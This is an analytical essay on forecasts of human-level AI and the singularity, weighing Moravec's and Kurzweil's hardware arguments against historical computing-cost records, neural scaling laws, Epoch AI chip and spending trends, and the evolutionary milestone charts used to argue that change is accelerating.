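Moravec's main evidence that hardware holds AI back was a long period when the computing power available to AI researchers almost stopped growing. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. But AI laboratories lost funding and moved to cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs began to recognize speech, read varied typefaces and steer vehicles across the country.

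Moravec recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker made a similar objection to the singularity in 2008, writing that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Kurzweil himself called brain-level hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain in fine detail and copying its design, with blood-cell-sized robots doing the scanning by about 2030.

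Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized this plan in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument in steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in neuroscience. Allen expected progress to slow instead, because the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. He called this the "complexity brake." He also thought a complete map of the brain would not be enough, just as a full diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight.

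Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the 2005 book. One of those arguments uses the size of the genome, which contains the instructions for building a brain, to set a limit on the brain's complexity. Kurzweil calculated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, less than many computer programs. The brain must therefore repeat a modest number of patterns many times. This fairly answers the claim that every circuit in the brain needs its own explanation, but it does not show that the explanation will come quickly, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to decipher. Kurzweil had conceded in 2010 that nobody could work out the brain's design from the genome alone.

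In the end, AI developers mostly built from scratch, training large neural networks on text and other data without a detailed theory or scan of the brain. Allen's complexity brake may well hold for neuroscience, but it did not stop AI. Kurzweil was wrong to expect brain scanning to lead the way, but he also mentioned the possibility that neural networks would learn to understand written documents and then read all of the world's literature, which was much closer to what happened. He expected computers to read this way by the 2010s, which was only slightly too early.

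### Chess ratings and scaling laws

Even if more computation improves AI, the improvement may be small. Ed Felten made this point in a second article for Princeton CITP in 2018, using the Elo ratings of chess programs. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent against them. For more than thirty years from the 1980s, the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly while computing capacity and algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially. Each doubling of computing power thus added roughly the same number of points.

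The same progress is exponential when measured as playing strength instead of Elo points, as in Ord's example. On either scale, the programs went from hopeless to better than any human. Steady gains will eventually cross any fixed threshold, so Felten's data are weak evidence against human-level machines. They are better evidence that a millionfold increase in computing does not make a machine a million times better at its task.

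In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured a similar relationship for language models. They trained models of many sizes to predict the next piece of a text, and recorded each model's loss, which is lower when its predictions are better. Loss fell smoothly as training compute rose. When the size of the model suited the amount of compute C, loss was proportional to C^(-0.05). Ten times as much compute therefore reduced the loss by about 11 percent (10^(-0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

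Relationships like this one are known as neural scaling laws. With them, developers could test the claim that intelligence follows from hardware, and could often predict the result before paying for a large training run. Each equal percentage reduction in loss requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If training compute grows tenfold every two years, loss falls by 11 percent in that time. If a developer's budget stays fixed and price-performance doubles every two years, the same reduction takes almost seven years.

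A model's performance also depends on how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's Chinchilla model outperformed one four times its size trained with the same amount of compute. The researchers' formula for a model's loss, or prediction error, also includes a minimum above zero, because no model can predict human writing perfectly.

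Scaling laws are a partial answer to Pinker and Allen. Once developers had a general learning method and enough data, more processing power brought broad improvements without their first having to understand thought. But the laws predict loss, and nobody knows what level of loss corresponds to human-level ability. The laws also do not include the brain's calculations per second.

Estimates of the brain's computing power also measure speed, whereas scaling laws concern the total computation used in learning. Thirty years of learning is about a billion seconds, which comes to 10^23 calculations at Moravec's estimate of 10^14 per second, or 2 × 10^25 at Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16. A computer running at 10^13 calculations per second would need about 300 years to reach even the lower total. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The comparison is rough, partly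 because evolution had already shaped the brain before any learning began, but it suggests one reason why human-level AI did not arrive with the first computers to match the brain's estimated speed.

### From human-level machines to a singularity

Kurzweil argued that a machine reaching human level would "necessarily soar past it". A computer can copy a skill from another computer in seconds, whereas each person who wants to speak French has to learn it individually. His company had spent years teaching one machine to recognize speech, and customers could then download the result. Electronic circuits are also millions of times faster than neurons. These are good reasons to expect machines to exceed human ability, but they do not imply any particular rate of progress afterward.

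The date of 2045 comes from a separate calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the 2005 book. In this calculation, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world will spend about $10^12 a year on computation. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, which together add at least 10^26 calculations per second each year, about the capacity of all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy that much, so each year's spending will add a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil considered this change profound enough to call it the singularity.

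Price-performance has to double thirty times to rise from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000. Doing so between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s requires a doubling about every six months. If it doubled steadily once a year, $1,000 would not buy 10^26 until the 2060s, and if it doubled every two years, not until the 2090s. The mid-2040s date therefore depends on the exponential growth rate continuing to rise.

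The calculation also equates computing capacity with intelligence. Under the 2020 scaling law, a billion times as much training compute would cut a model's loss by about 65 percent, and by less after accounting for the minimum loss that more compute cannot remove. Developers could instead use the hardware to run a vast number of AI workers at once, which might change the world even if no single worker were much more intelligent. But the total number of calculations per second cannot establish what those workers could achieve together.

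In a piece published by Princeton CITP, Felten applied the lesson of chess to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. If a machine's skill at designing better machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, then its intelligence after time T grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than linearly. Felten thought such diminishing returns in machine design were very plausible, but had no direct evidence of them.

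### The forecasts in late 2026

Accounts of Moravec's forecasts often describe a shift from 2010 to 2040. In 1988 he predicted that supercomputers would have the power for human-level intelligence by 2010, and in 1998 he expected human-level AI by 2040. Much of the thirty-year difference arises because the first forecast is about the most expensive hardware and the second is about finished machines. Moravec's own account describes a more gradual change. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could build a large enough computer in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected one in about twenty years, given the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he forecast a $10,000 machine with the brain's power by 2020 or 2030, and in the late 1990s a $1,000 machine by about 2030. His estimate of the brain's power had meanwhile risen a hundredfold.

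The hardware forecasts are the easiest to check. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080 graphics card, released in January 2025 for $999, performs about 5.6 × 10^13 standard calculations per second. Nvidia's highest figure, which uses very low-precision numbers, is about 1.8 × 10^15 per second.

| Forecast | Expected date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10^13 calculations per second in a supercomputer | By 2010 | Reached by the early 2000s |
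| Moravec: 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | About half reached in 2025 by the standard count, exceeded by the generous one |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10^16 in a supercomputer | 2010 | Reached by 2013 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | About 2020 to 2023 | Missed, and still at least 11 times too low in 2025 |

Moravec's hardware dates have held up well. Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was a few years early, and his forecast for cheap machines was much too optimistic, as one would expect if the doubling time had stopped shrinking.

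Of 108 broader predictions that he made for 2009, Kurzweil judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. IEEE Spectrum objected that many were vague enough to allow almost any result. For example, Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If this meant only that small devices would take over some of their functions, it was already true when he said it.

His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is more important and still open. He repeated it in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, saying that computers would by then match people even in areas where people were still better. In 2010 many neuroscientists and AI researchers thought the timeline highly unrealistic. By late 2026 AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems, and the date no longer seemed extreme. People still directed most of the research involving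 AI systems, however.

If the 2029 forecast comes true, cheap hardware will not be the main reason. Moravec assumed that nobody would dedicate a $20 million computer to imitating one person when millions of people were available, so AI would have to wait for machines that cost about $1,000. Companies instead spent far more than $20 million on training single models, because they could copy each one and sell its work to millions of customers. Moravec foresaw this kind of copying, and expected large computers at a factory to train programs for many small robots, but he did not predict earlier dates because of it.

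## What the records of computing cost and capacity show

The computing-power explanation depends on a steady growth rate, while Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on a rising one. Some of the available records track the price of a calculation or the number of transistors on a chip. Others track the total capacity of the world's machines or the computation that goes into a single AI model, both of which buyers can raise just by spending more.

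### The price of a calculation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) compiled the longest price record, with prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He set the speed of hand calculation at one unit, roughly the pace of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked addition times for the early machines, a formula that included memory and calculating speed for mainframes, and benchmark programs for later computers.

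Adjusted for inflation, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, nearly all of it after the Second World War. Nordhaus's statistical test dates the break in the trend to 1944, though the neighboring years fit almost as well. His rates are logarithmic, so the time it takes for a dollar to buy twice as much computation is 0.69 divided by the rate.

| Period | Fall in price per year (logarithmic) | Doubling time of price-performance |
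|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

Moravec and Kurzweil saw a much smoother acceleration than Nordhaus's data show. Moravec estimated that machines were a thousand times faster than hand calculation by 1940, but in Nordhaus's data the best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times faster. A double exponential requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, but after the war it lengthened for four decades and then suddenly dropped. Progress did speed up over longer periods, from 37 percent a year in 1945–1980 to 64 percent after 1980, but this looks more like a single step than a continuous acceleration.

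Some of the unevenness may come from the measurements. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s, and the slowest decade falls close to when he switched from the formula to benchmarks. Benchmarks can also disagree. For the same 30 machines, sold over eleven months in 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar rose by 24 percent a year on one benchmark and 38 percent on another. These errors are small beside a trillionfold change, but they matter for detecting a gradual change in the doubling time.

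In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly after Nordhaus's data end, even when they accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing. But they also found that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

### Total capacity from 1986 to 2007

Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, estimated how many instructions per second all the world's computers could carry out. They separated general-purpose machines, such as personal computers, phones and servers, from application-specific chips, such as graphics processors and the controllers inside cars and microwave ovens. General-purpose capacity grew by 61 percent a year and application-specific capacity by 86 percent, so they doubled about every 17 and 13 months, respectively. From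 a slightly earlier version of the data, The Technium derives doubling times of 18 months for general-purpose computing, 34 for telecommunications and 40 for storage.

Growth in the combined total accelerated. The total rose 31-fold between 1986 and 1993, 80-fold in the next seven years and 109-fold in the seven after that, or 63, 87 and 95 percent a year. This could happen without any single technology speeding up, because when two quantities grow at different constant rates, the growth rate of their sum rises toward that of the faster one. General-purpose machines supplied 41 percent of the total in 1986 and only 3 percent in 2007, so the faster-growing group came to supply nearly all of it. The last rate, 95 percent, is higher than even that group's average, perhaps because of a similar shift within the group as graphics processors overtook controllers.

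### The dispute over Moore's law

Moore's law began with five data points, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, plotted them in 1965 and concluded that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips available and forecast a doubling every two years. By the 1980s people were quoting a doubling time of 18 months, and they later applied that figure to processor speed and the price of computing.

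In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi tested these versions and rejected them all. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the decade after 1971, every 33 months after the 80386 came out, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The quality-adjusted price of desktop computers halved about every 50 months from 1976 to 1989, every 28 months in the early 1990s and every 24 months at the end of that decade. Growth in transistor counts was slowing while the fall in prices was speeding up, and neither matched the 18-month rule. Tuomi concluded that the industry had not followed an exponential trend.

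In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil defended the claim of exponential growth and treated Moore's law as only one stage in a longer history of computing. Tuomi's own figures give him some support. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is about 14 doublings in 29 years, or one every two years, as Moore forecast in 1975. Doubling every 18 months would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.5 billion transistors. The Pentium 4 figure slightly overstates the growth, because most of its transistors were memory, which manufacturers can pack more densely than processing circuits.

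Tuomi was right about the popular 18-month rule and about the unevenness of growth, but wrong to think that uneven growth rules out a long-run exponential. Irregular growth is compatible with the computing-power explanation if the average doubling time stays roughly constant.

The two sides also measured different prices, and the price of a calculation can easily fall faster than the price of a whole computer. Tuomi relied on indexes for whole computers, including the disk, screen and keyboard, that estimate quality from what buyers pay for each feature. Nordhaus measured only how fast a machine completes set tasks, and found much steeper price declines than the official statistics show.

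### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. For decades, smaller transistors allowed faster clocks, but around 2005 heat stalled clock speeds at 3 to 4 billion cycles per second, while transistor counts kept rising. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed.

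In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how shrinking transistors could make a chip faster without making it hotter. When engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 times its former length and width, twice as many fit in the same area. Engineers could once also cut the capacitance and voltage to 0.7 times their former values and run the clock 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then used about half as much power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4), so twice as many transistors used about the same total power.

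Dennard scaling ended because chipmakers could not keep lowering the voltage. At very low voltages, a transistor does not switch off completely and leaks current even when idle. With the voltage fixed, shrinking a transistor to 0.7 times its former width and running it 1.4 times as fast leaves its power almost unchanged (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1), so doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat. Chipmakers therefore held clock speeds roughly constant and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

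Using several processors speeds up a task only when programmers can divide it into parts that run at the same time. Training a neural network suits this approach well, because it consists largely of multiplications that do not depend on one another. Graphics processors, which have thousands of small calculating units, took over this work. Measured by clock speed, computing stopped growing in about 2005, just before the rapid growth in computation for AI.

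Shrinking the transistors became harder too. According to Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, transistor density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 until 2002. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote in *The End of Moore's Law* that the trend had ended after fifty years, but he expected its end to open new opportunities. The price of computation can keep falling after transistors stop shrinking quickly, because designers can build chips for one kind of work.

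### AI chips since 2023

The research group Epoch AI publishes the main current figures. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, gives the growth rates below, where "frontier models" means the largest models of their time.

| Measure | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
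| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |

The 49 percent annual growth in price-performance is the rate of an exponential trend through the twelve quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. For each quarter, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type sold by that type's peak performance, added up the results for 24 types, and divided the total by what buyers spent on those chips in 2025 dollars. Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers the chip handles, so a chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same.

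Price-performance grew unevenly during those three years. Until mid-2024 it rose only 6 percent a year, because most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, whose prices barely changed. Nvidia then released its Blackwell generation. The first Blackwell chip, the GB200, gave about 1.75 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and the GB300 gave 2.3 times as much. By the end of 2025 these two chips accounted for almost four-fifths of spending, and average price-performance was roughly doubling each year.

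The growth rate of 49 percent a year is based on only three years and one change of hardware generation, but a longer comparison gives a similar result. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016, and nine years of growth at 49 percent would give a factor of 36. An older Epoch AI estimate was lower, at 35 percent a year, but its interval of 25 to 47 percent overlaps that of the new estimate.

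Prices also depend on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e chip gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. If competition cut that margin, performance per dollar would jump without any improvement in technology.

A rate of 49 percent a year is 40 percent in Nordhaus's logarithmic terms. This is close to his figure for 1945–1980 and well below his figure for the years after 1980. The comparison is rough because the machines and tests differ, but it gives no sign that computation is getting cheaper at an ever faster rate.

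The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but growth has since slowed to 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Training compute has grown more steadily, at 4.4 times a year since 2010 by Epoch AI's estimate. Training the image-recognition network AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 calculations in 2012, and training the language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 in 2020.

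### How much of the growth comes from spending

Training compute is the amount spent multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. If spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.49, compute grows by a factor of about 5.2, close to the measured 5. Because the factors multiply, we use logarithms to divide the growth between them. The natural logarithms of 1.49 and 3.5 are 0.40 and 1.25, for a total of 1.65. Cheaper computation therefore accounts for 0.40/1.65, or about a quarter, of the growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

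The close match is partly luck, because the price-performance data cover 2023 to 2025 while the compute trend starts in 2020. With the older estimate of 35 percent annual price-performance growth, compute would grow 4.7-fold a year and cheaper computation would account for a fifth of the growth. Spending accounts for most of the growth under either estimate. If budgets had stayed flat, price-performance growth of 49 percent a year would have multiplied training compute by 11 over six years, whereas fivefold annual growth multiplies it by more than 15,000 over the same period.

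Cheaper computation accounts for a larger share of the growth, more than two-fifths, for AI chips as a whole. Dividing their growth of 2.5 times a year by 1.49, the yearly factor by which computation per dollar improves, leaves spending growth of about 68 percent a year. Developers of frontier models have increased their budgets much faster than the rest of the market.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to three factors. Each year, the speed of each chip grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training runs by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for about a quarter. Chip speed is not the same as price-performance, since faster chips usually cost more. But extra chips and longer runs both cost money, so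 the analysis also shows how much the trend depends on spending.

Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in training compute. A developer who starts later can use better chips and training methods, and can overtake a rival who started earlier. For this reason, Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027. Run lengths have grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. If they stopped growing, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, unless developers added chips faster.

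### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Investment in AI chips and data centers is already large enough that the size of the world economy could constrain its growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast that this investment would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If all AI investment grew that fast while world output grew by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, AI investment would pass 10 percent of world output in about five years and exceed total world output in about ten.

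The leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Keeping up fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year, starting from around $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

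Developers' spending had not leveled off by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But in June Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build the data centers, would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once it does, the companies have to borrow, raise new capital or draw on savings, so they depend more on investors' confidence that AI will be profitable.

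### Chip supply, power and physical limits

Demand can raise the price of computation even while the technology improves. In the first months of 2026, supply was tight and the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent. Epoch AI thought that purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. The 49 percent figure covers an earlier period and measures the purchase price of chips rather than rents.

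Electric power is a slower constraint. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that capacity tripled every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. More efficient chips reduce the power needed for each calculation, but growth in computing has far outpaced those savings.

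A gigawatt-scale data center also takes about two years to build, so companies must commit to sites long before they know how much computing they will need. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the doubling time will have lengthened to almost eleven months.

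The known physical limits are further away. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, which is known as Landauer's limit. An H100 uses about 700 watts to perform 10^15 operations per second, or 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would use more than 200,000 times the minimum energy. That leaves room for about 18 doublings of efficiency, though transistor chips of the present kind may stop improving much earlier.

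### Steady, rising and falling growth rates

| Measure | Behavior of the growth rate |
|---|---|
| Price-performance of computers since 1945 | Uneven; highest from 1985 to 2006, lower since the mid-2010s |
| Clock speed | Fell to almost zero around 2005 |
| Transistors on Intel processors, 1971–2000 | Uneven, but close to one doubling every two years on average |
| World computing capacity, 1986–2007 | Rising, at least partly because of a changing mix of chips |
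| Price-performance of AI chips | No clear change since 2016, but the record is short |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | Falling, from about 6 times a year in 2023 to 2.5 times |
| Training compute | Roughly steady at 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 |

Only world computing capacity accelerated over several successive periods, and that measure depends on spending and the mix of chips as well as on technology. The records support the computing-power explanation better than Kurzweil's double exponential, since price-performance has kept doubling for eighty years, though at irregular intervals. But the rapid growth of training compute is a poor guide to how long that growth can last. If training compute grows fivefold each year, a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. If budgets stopped growing and price-performance kept rising by 49 percent a year, the same increase would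 take about seventeen years.

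## The argument from shortening gaps between milestones

Records of computing cover only one industry. To argue that change as a whole is accelerating, supporters usually list major events from the origin of life to the computer. The gaps between events shrink from billions of years at the start of the list to decades at the end. Supporters find that the gaps shrink in a regular way and extend the pattern toward a date when the gaps would reach zero.

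### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is one proposed reason for the gaps to shrink. In his 2001 account, an evolutionary process uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially, as do "returns" such as speed and cost-effectiveness. As a process becomes more effective, it attracts more resources, which raises the growth rate itself. New methods replace exhausted ones, as in the history of computing. He argued that the law covers biology as well as technology, since DNA guided the evolution of brains, and brains then invented tools much faster than natural selection could produce new organs.

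Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every decade, and concluded that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure comes from counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade, at twice the rate of 2000, counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Counting each decade at its starting rate gives 10,230, and letting the rate rise continuously gives about 14,800.

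The same method gives 20 years of progress for the whole 20th century (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), which is the figure in *The Singularity Is Near*. But it leaves only about one week of progress for everything before 1900, including the steam engine and the origin of life. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* raised a similar objection. If progress doubles every ten years, the decade from 1992 to 2002 brought as much progress as the million years before it. Kurzweil can reply that the doubling time used to be longer, since his law allows the growth rate to rise. In that case, the ten-year doubling time describes only the recent past, and the evidence for it has to come from that period.

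Kurzweil's evidence is thin. He measured the pace by how long new communication technologies took to reach a quarter of the US population. Radio took 31 years and the World Wide Web took 7. Between the two, the adoption time halved every 44 years on average. Kurzweil's much shorter doubling time comes only from the last step, from the mobile phone to the Web, and the Web spread among people who already had computers and telephone lines. If the rate of progress doubled every 44 years, the 21st century would bring about 240 years of progress instead of Kurzweil's 20,000.

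### Milestones from the origin of life to the internet

Kurzweil's best-known chart of milestones, "Countdown to Singularity", plots how long ago each event happened against the number of years before the next one. The gaps run from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

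Theodore Modis combined thirteen lists into 28 "canonical milestones", each a cluster of similar or related events. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reprints 27 of them, including those below.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of the time before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
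| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First mammals | 210 million | 71 million | 34% |
| Split between chimpanzees and humans | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% |
| Control of fire | 325,000 | 125,000 | 38% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 55% |
| Renaissance | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Modern physics, cars and aviation | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Nuclear energy, transistor, structure of DNA | 50 | 45 | 90% |

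The last gap, which ends with the internet and the sequencing of genomes in 1995, is about 44 million times shorter than the first in the table. Yet in the full list, every gap except the last is between 34 and 75 percent of the time remaining until 2000. Gaps that stay roughly proportional to the time left before some date are characteristic of hyperbolic growth.

The milestones do not support a fixed ten-year doubling time, which would produce a very different list. If the latest gap was 45 years and gaps had halved every decade, the typical gap a century earlier would have been 46,000 years. If the milestones are a fair sample of history, they support something closer to the accelerating-change explanation, in which the doubling time itself has shortened over billions of years.

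### How the events were chosen

The biologist PZ Myers objected to the early part of Kurzweil's chart, which treats the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as innovations. Myers, quoted in Other Side Reflections (2011), pointed out that cow ancestry has similar divisions, so for most of the chart cows "were tracking along with us primates".

The labels on the chart include mammals, primates, the ape superfamily, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group belongs to the one before it, so the later ones have to be younger. Biologists also draw finer distinctions among close relatives of humans than among distant ones, which makes the gaps shrink toward the present. The gaps could shrink in much the same way in a list that ran from mammals through hoofed mammals and ruminants to domestic cattle, even though that list doesn't lead to technology.

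The choice of recent events is just as open to dispute. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) questioned why the chart included the personal computer but not the Moon landing or the ancient steam engine. Such omissions matter most near the end of the list, where one extra event can halve a gap. For example, adding the Moon landing would split the roughly three decades between the computer and the personal computer.

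Kurzweil had already given a good answer in 2005 to anyone who suspected that he picked his events to fit the line. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events", and plotted fifteen lists together to show this. The lists came from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined points form a thicker line with the same slope.

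But the fifteen lists are not independent. Modis wrote two of them and supplied exact dates for three others. Another is a chapter in the proceedings of a symposium that provided a further list. More importantly, modern scholars compiled all fifteen, and many of these scholars were explaining how the present world came about. If they share a tendency to divide recent history more finely, adding lists makes that bias look more like a real pattern.

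Combining lists also introduces errors. Modis gave each cluster the average date of its events, which put the extinction of the dinosaurs at 54.6 million years ago instead of 66 million. But an error of that size is barely visible on a logarithmic chart and cannot explain gaps that shrink by a factor of millions.

### Memory for recent events

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that the acceleration may be partly an illusion, because people remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones. For example, suppose that equally important events have happened once a century for the past 6,400 years. A historian with room for only seven keeps those from 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The gaps are 3,200 years, 1,600, 800 and so on down to 100. Each gap is half the one before and half the time from its start to the present, much like the gaps in Modis's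 list, even though the events happened at a constant rate.

The loss of older evidence adds to the effect. Most ancient inventors left no records and most early organisms left no fossils, so a list of known events will have fewer entries for older periods even if its author is unbiased.

Memory is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since stone tools barely changed for long stretches of prehistory. Direct measurements are a better check. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* uses figures on transport and communication to argue that the acceleration is real. Magellan's ships needed more than two years to sail around the world, a plane in 1945 needed two weeks, and a supersonic plane needs less than a day. A courier carrying a letter for a month delivers about 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph carried about 3 bits per second, computer links in the 1960s carried 300,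 and the best optical fibers carry billions.

The communication figures show a shrinking doubling time. Speeds took more than a century to rise from 3 to 300 bits per second, doubling about every 18 years. They then rose from 300 to billions in about four decades, doubling roughly every two years. The second rate exaggerates the change because it compares an early link with the best fibers available, but even basic modems reached 60,000 bits per second in the same period, doubling every five years or so. Heylighen attributes such gains to a feedback in which more efficient technology frees time and energy for research. His hyperbolic extrapolation gives a singularity around 2040.

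However, Heylighen chose technologies that had improved dramatically, so his examples also have a selection problem. US patents are a broader record that doesn't depend on what people remember. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of patents grew very rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially after that. The number of distinct technology codes, which patent officials use to classify inventions, grew only linearly until 1980. Patents vary greatly in importance and their numbers depend on the law, so this is weak evidence about progress itself. Still, the record shows no sign of the shrinking doubling time that the milestone lists suggest for the same period.

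### Why the chart points to the present

The "Countdown to Singularity" chart would not be a forecast even if its list of milestones were perfect. In The Technium, Kevin Kelly objected that the chart's singularity always falls at the moment when someone draws the chart, the same objection he made to the "knee" of an exponential. A made-up list of six events shows how this happens.

| Event | Years before 2000 | Years before 1800 | Years to the next event |
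|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 999,800 | 900,000 |
| B | 100,000 | 99,800 | 90,000 |
| C | 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| D | 1,000 | 800 | 900 |
| E | 100 | Still to come | 90 |
| F | 10 | Still to come | |

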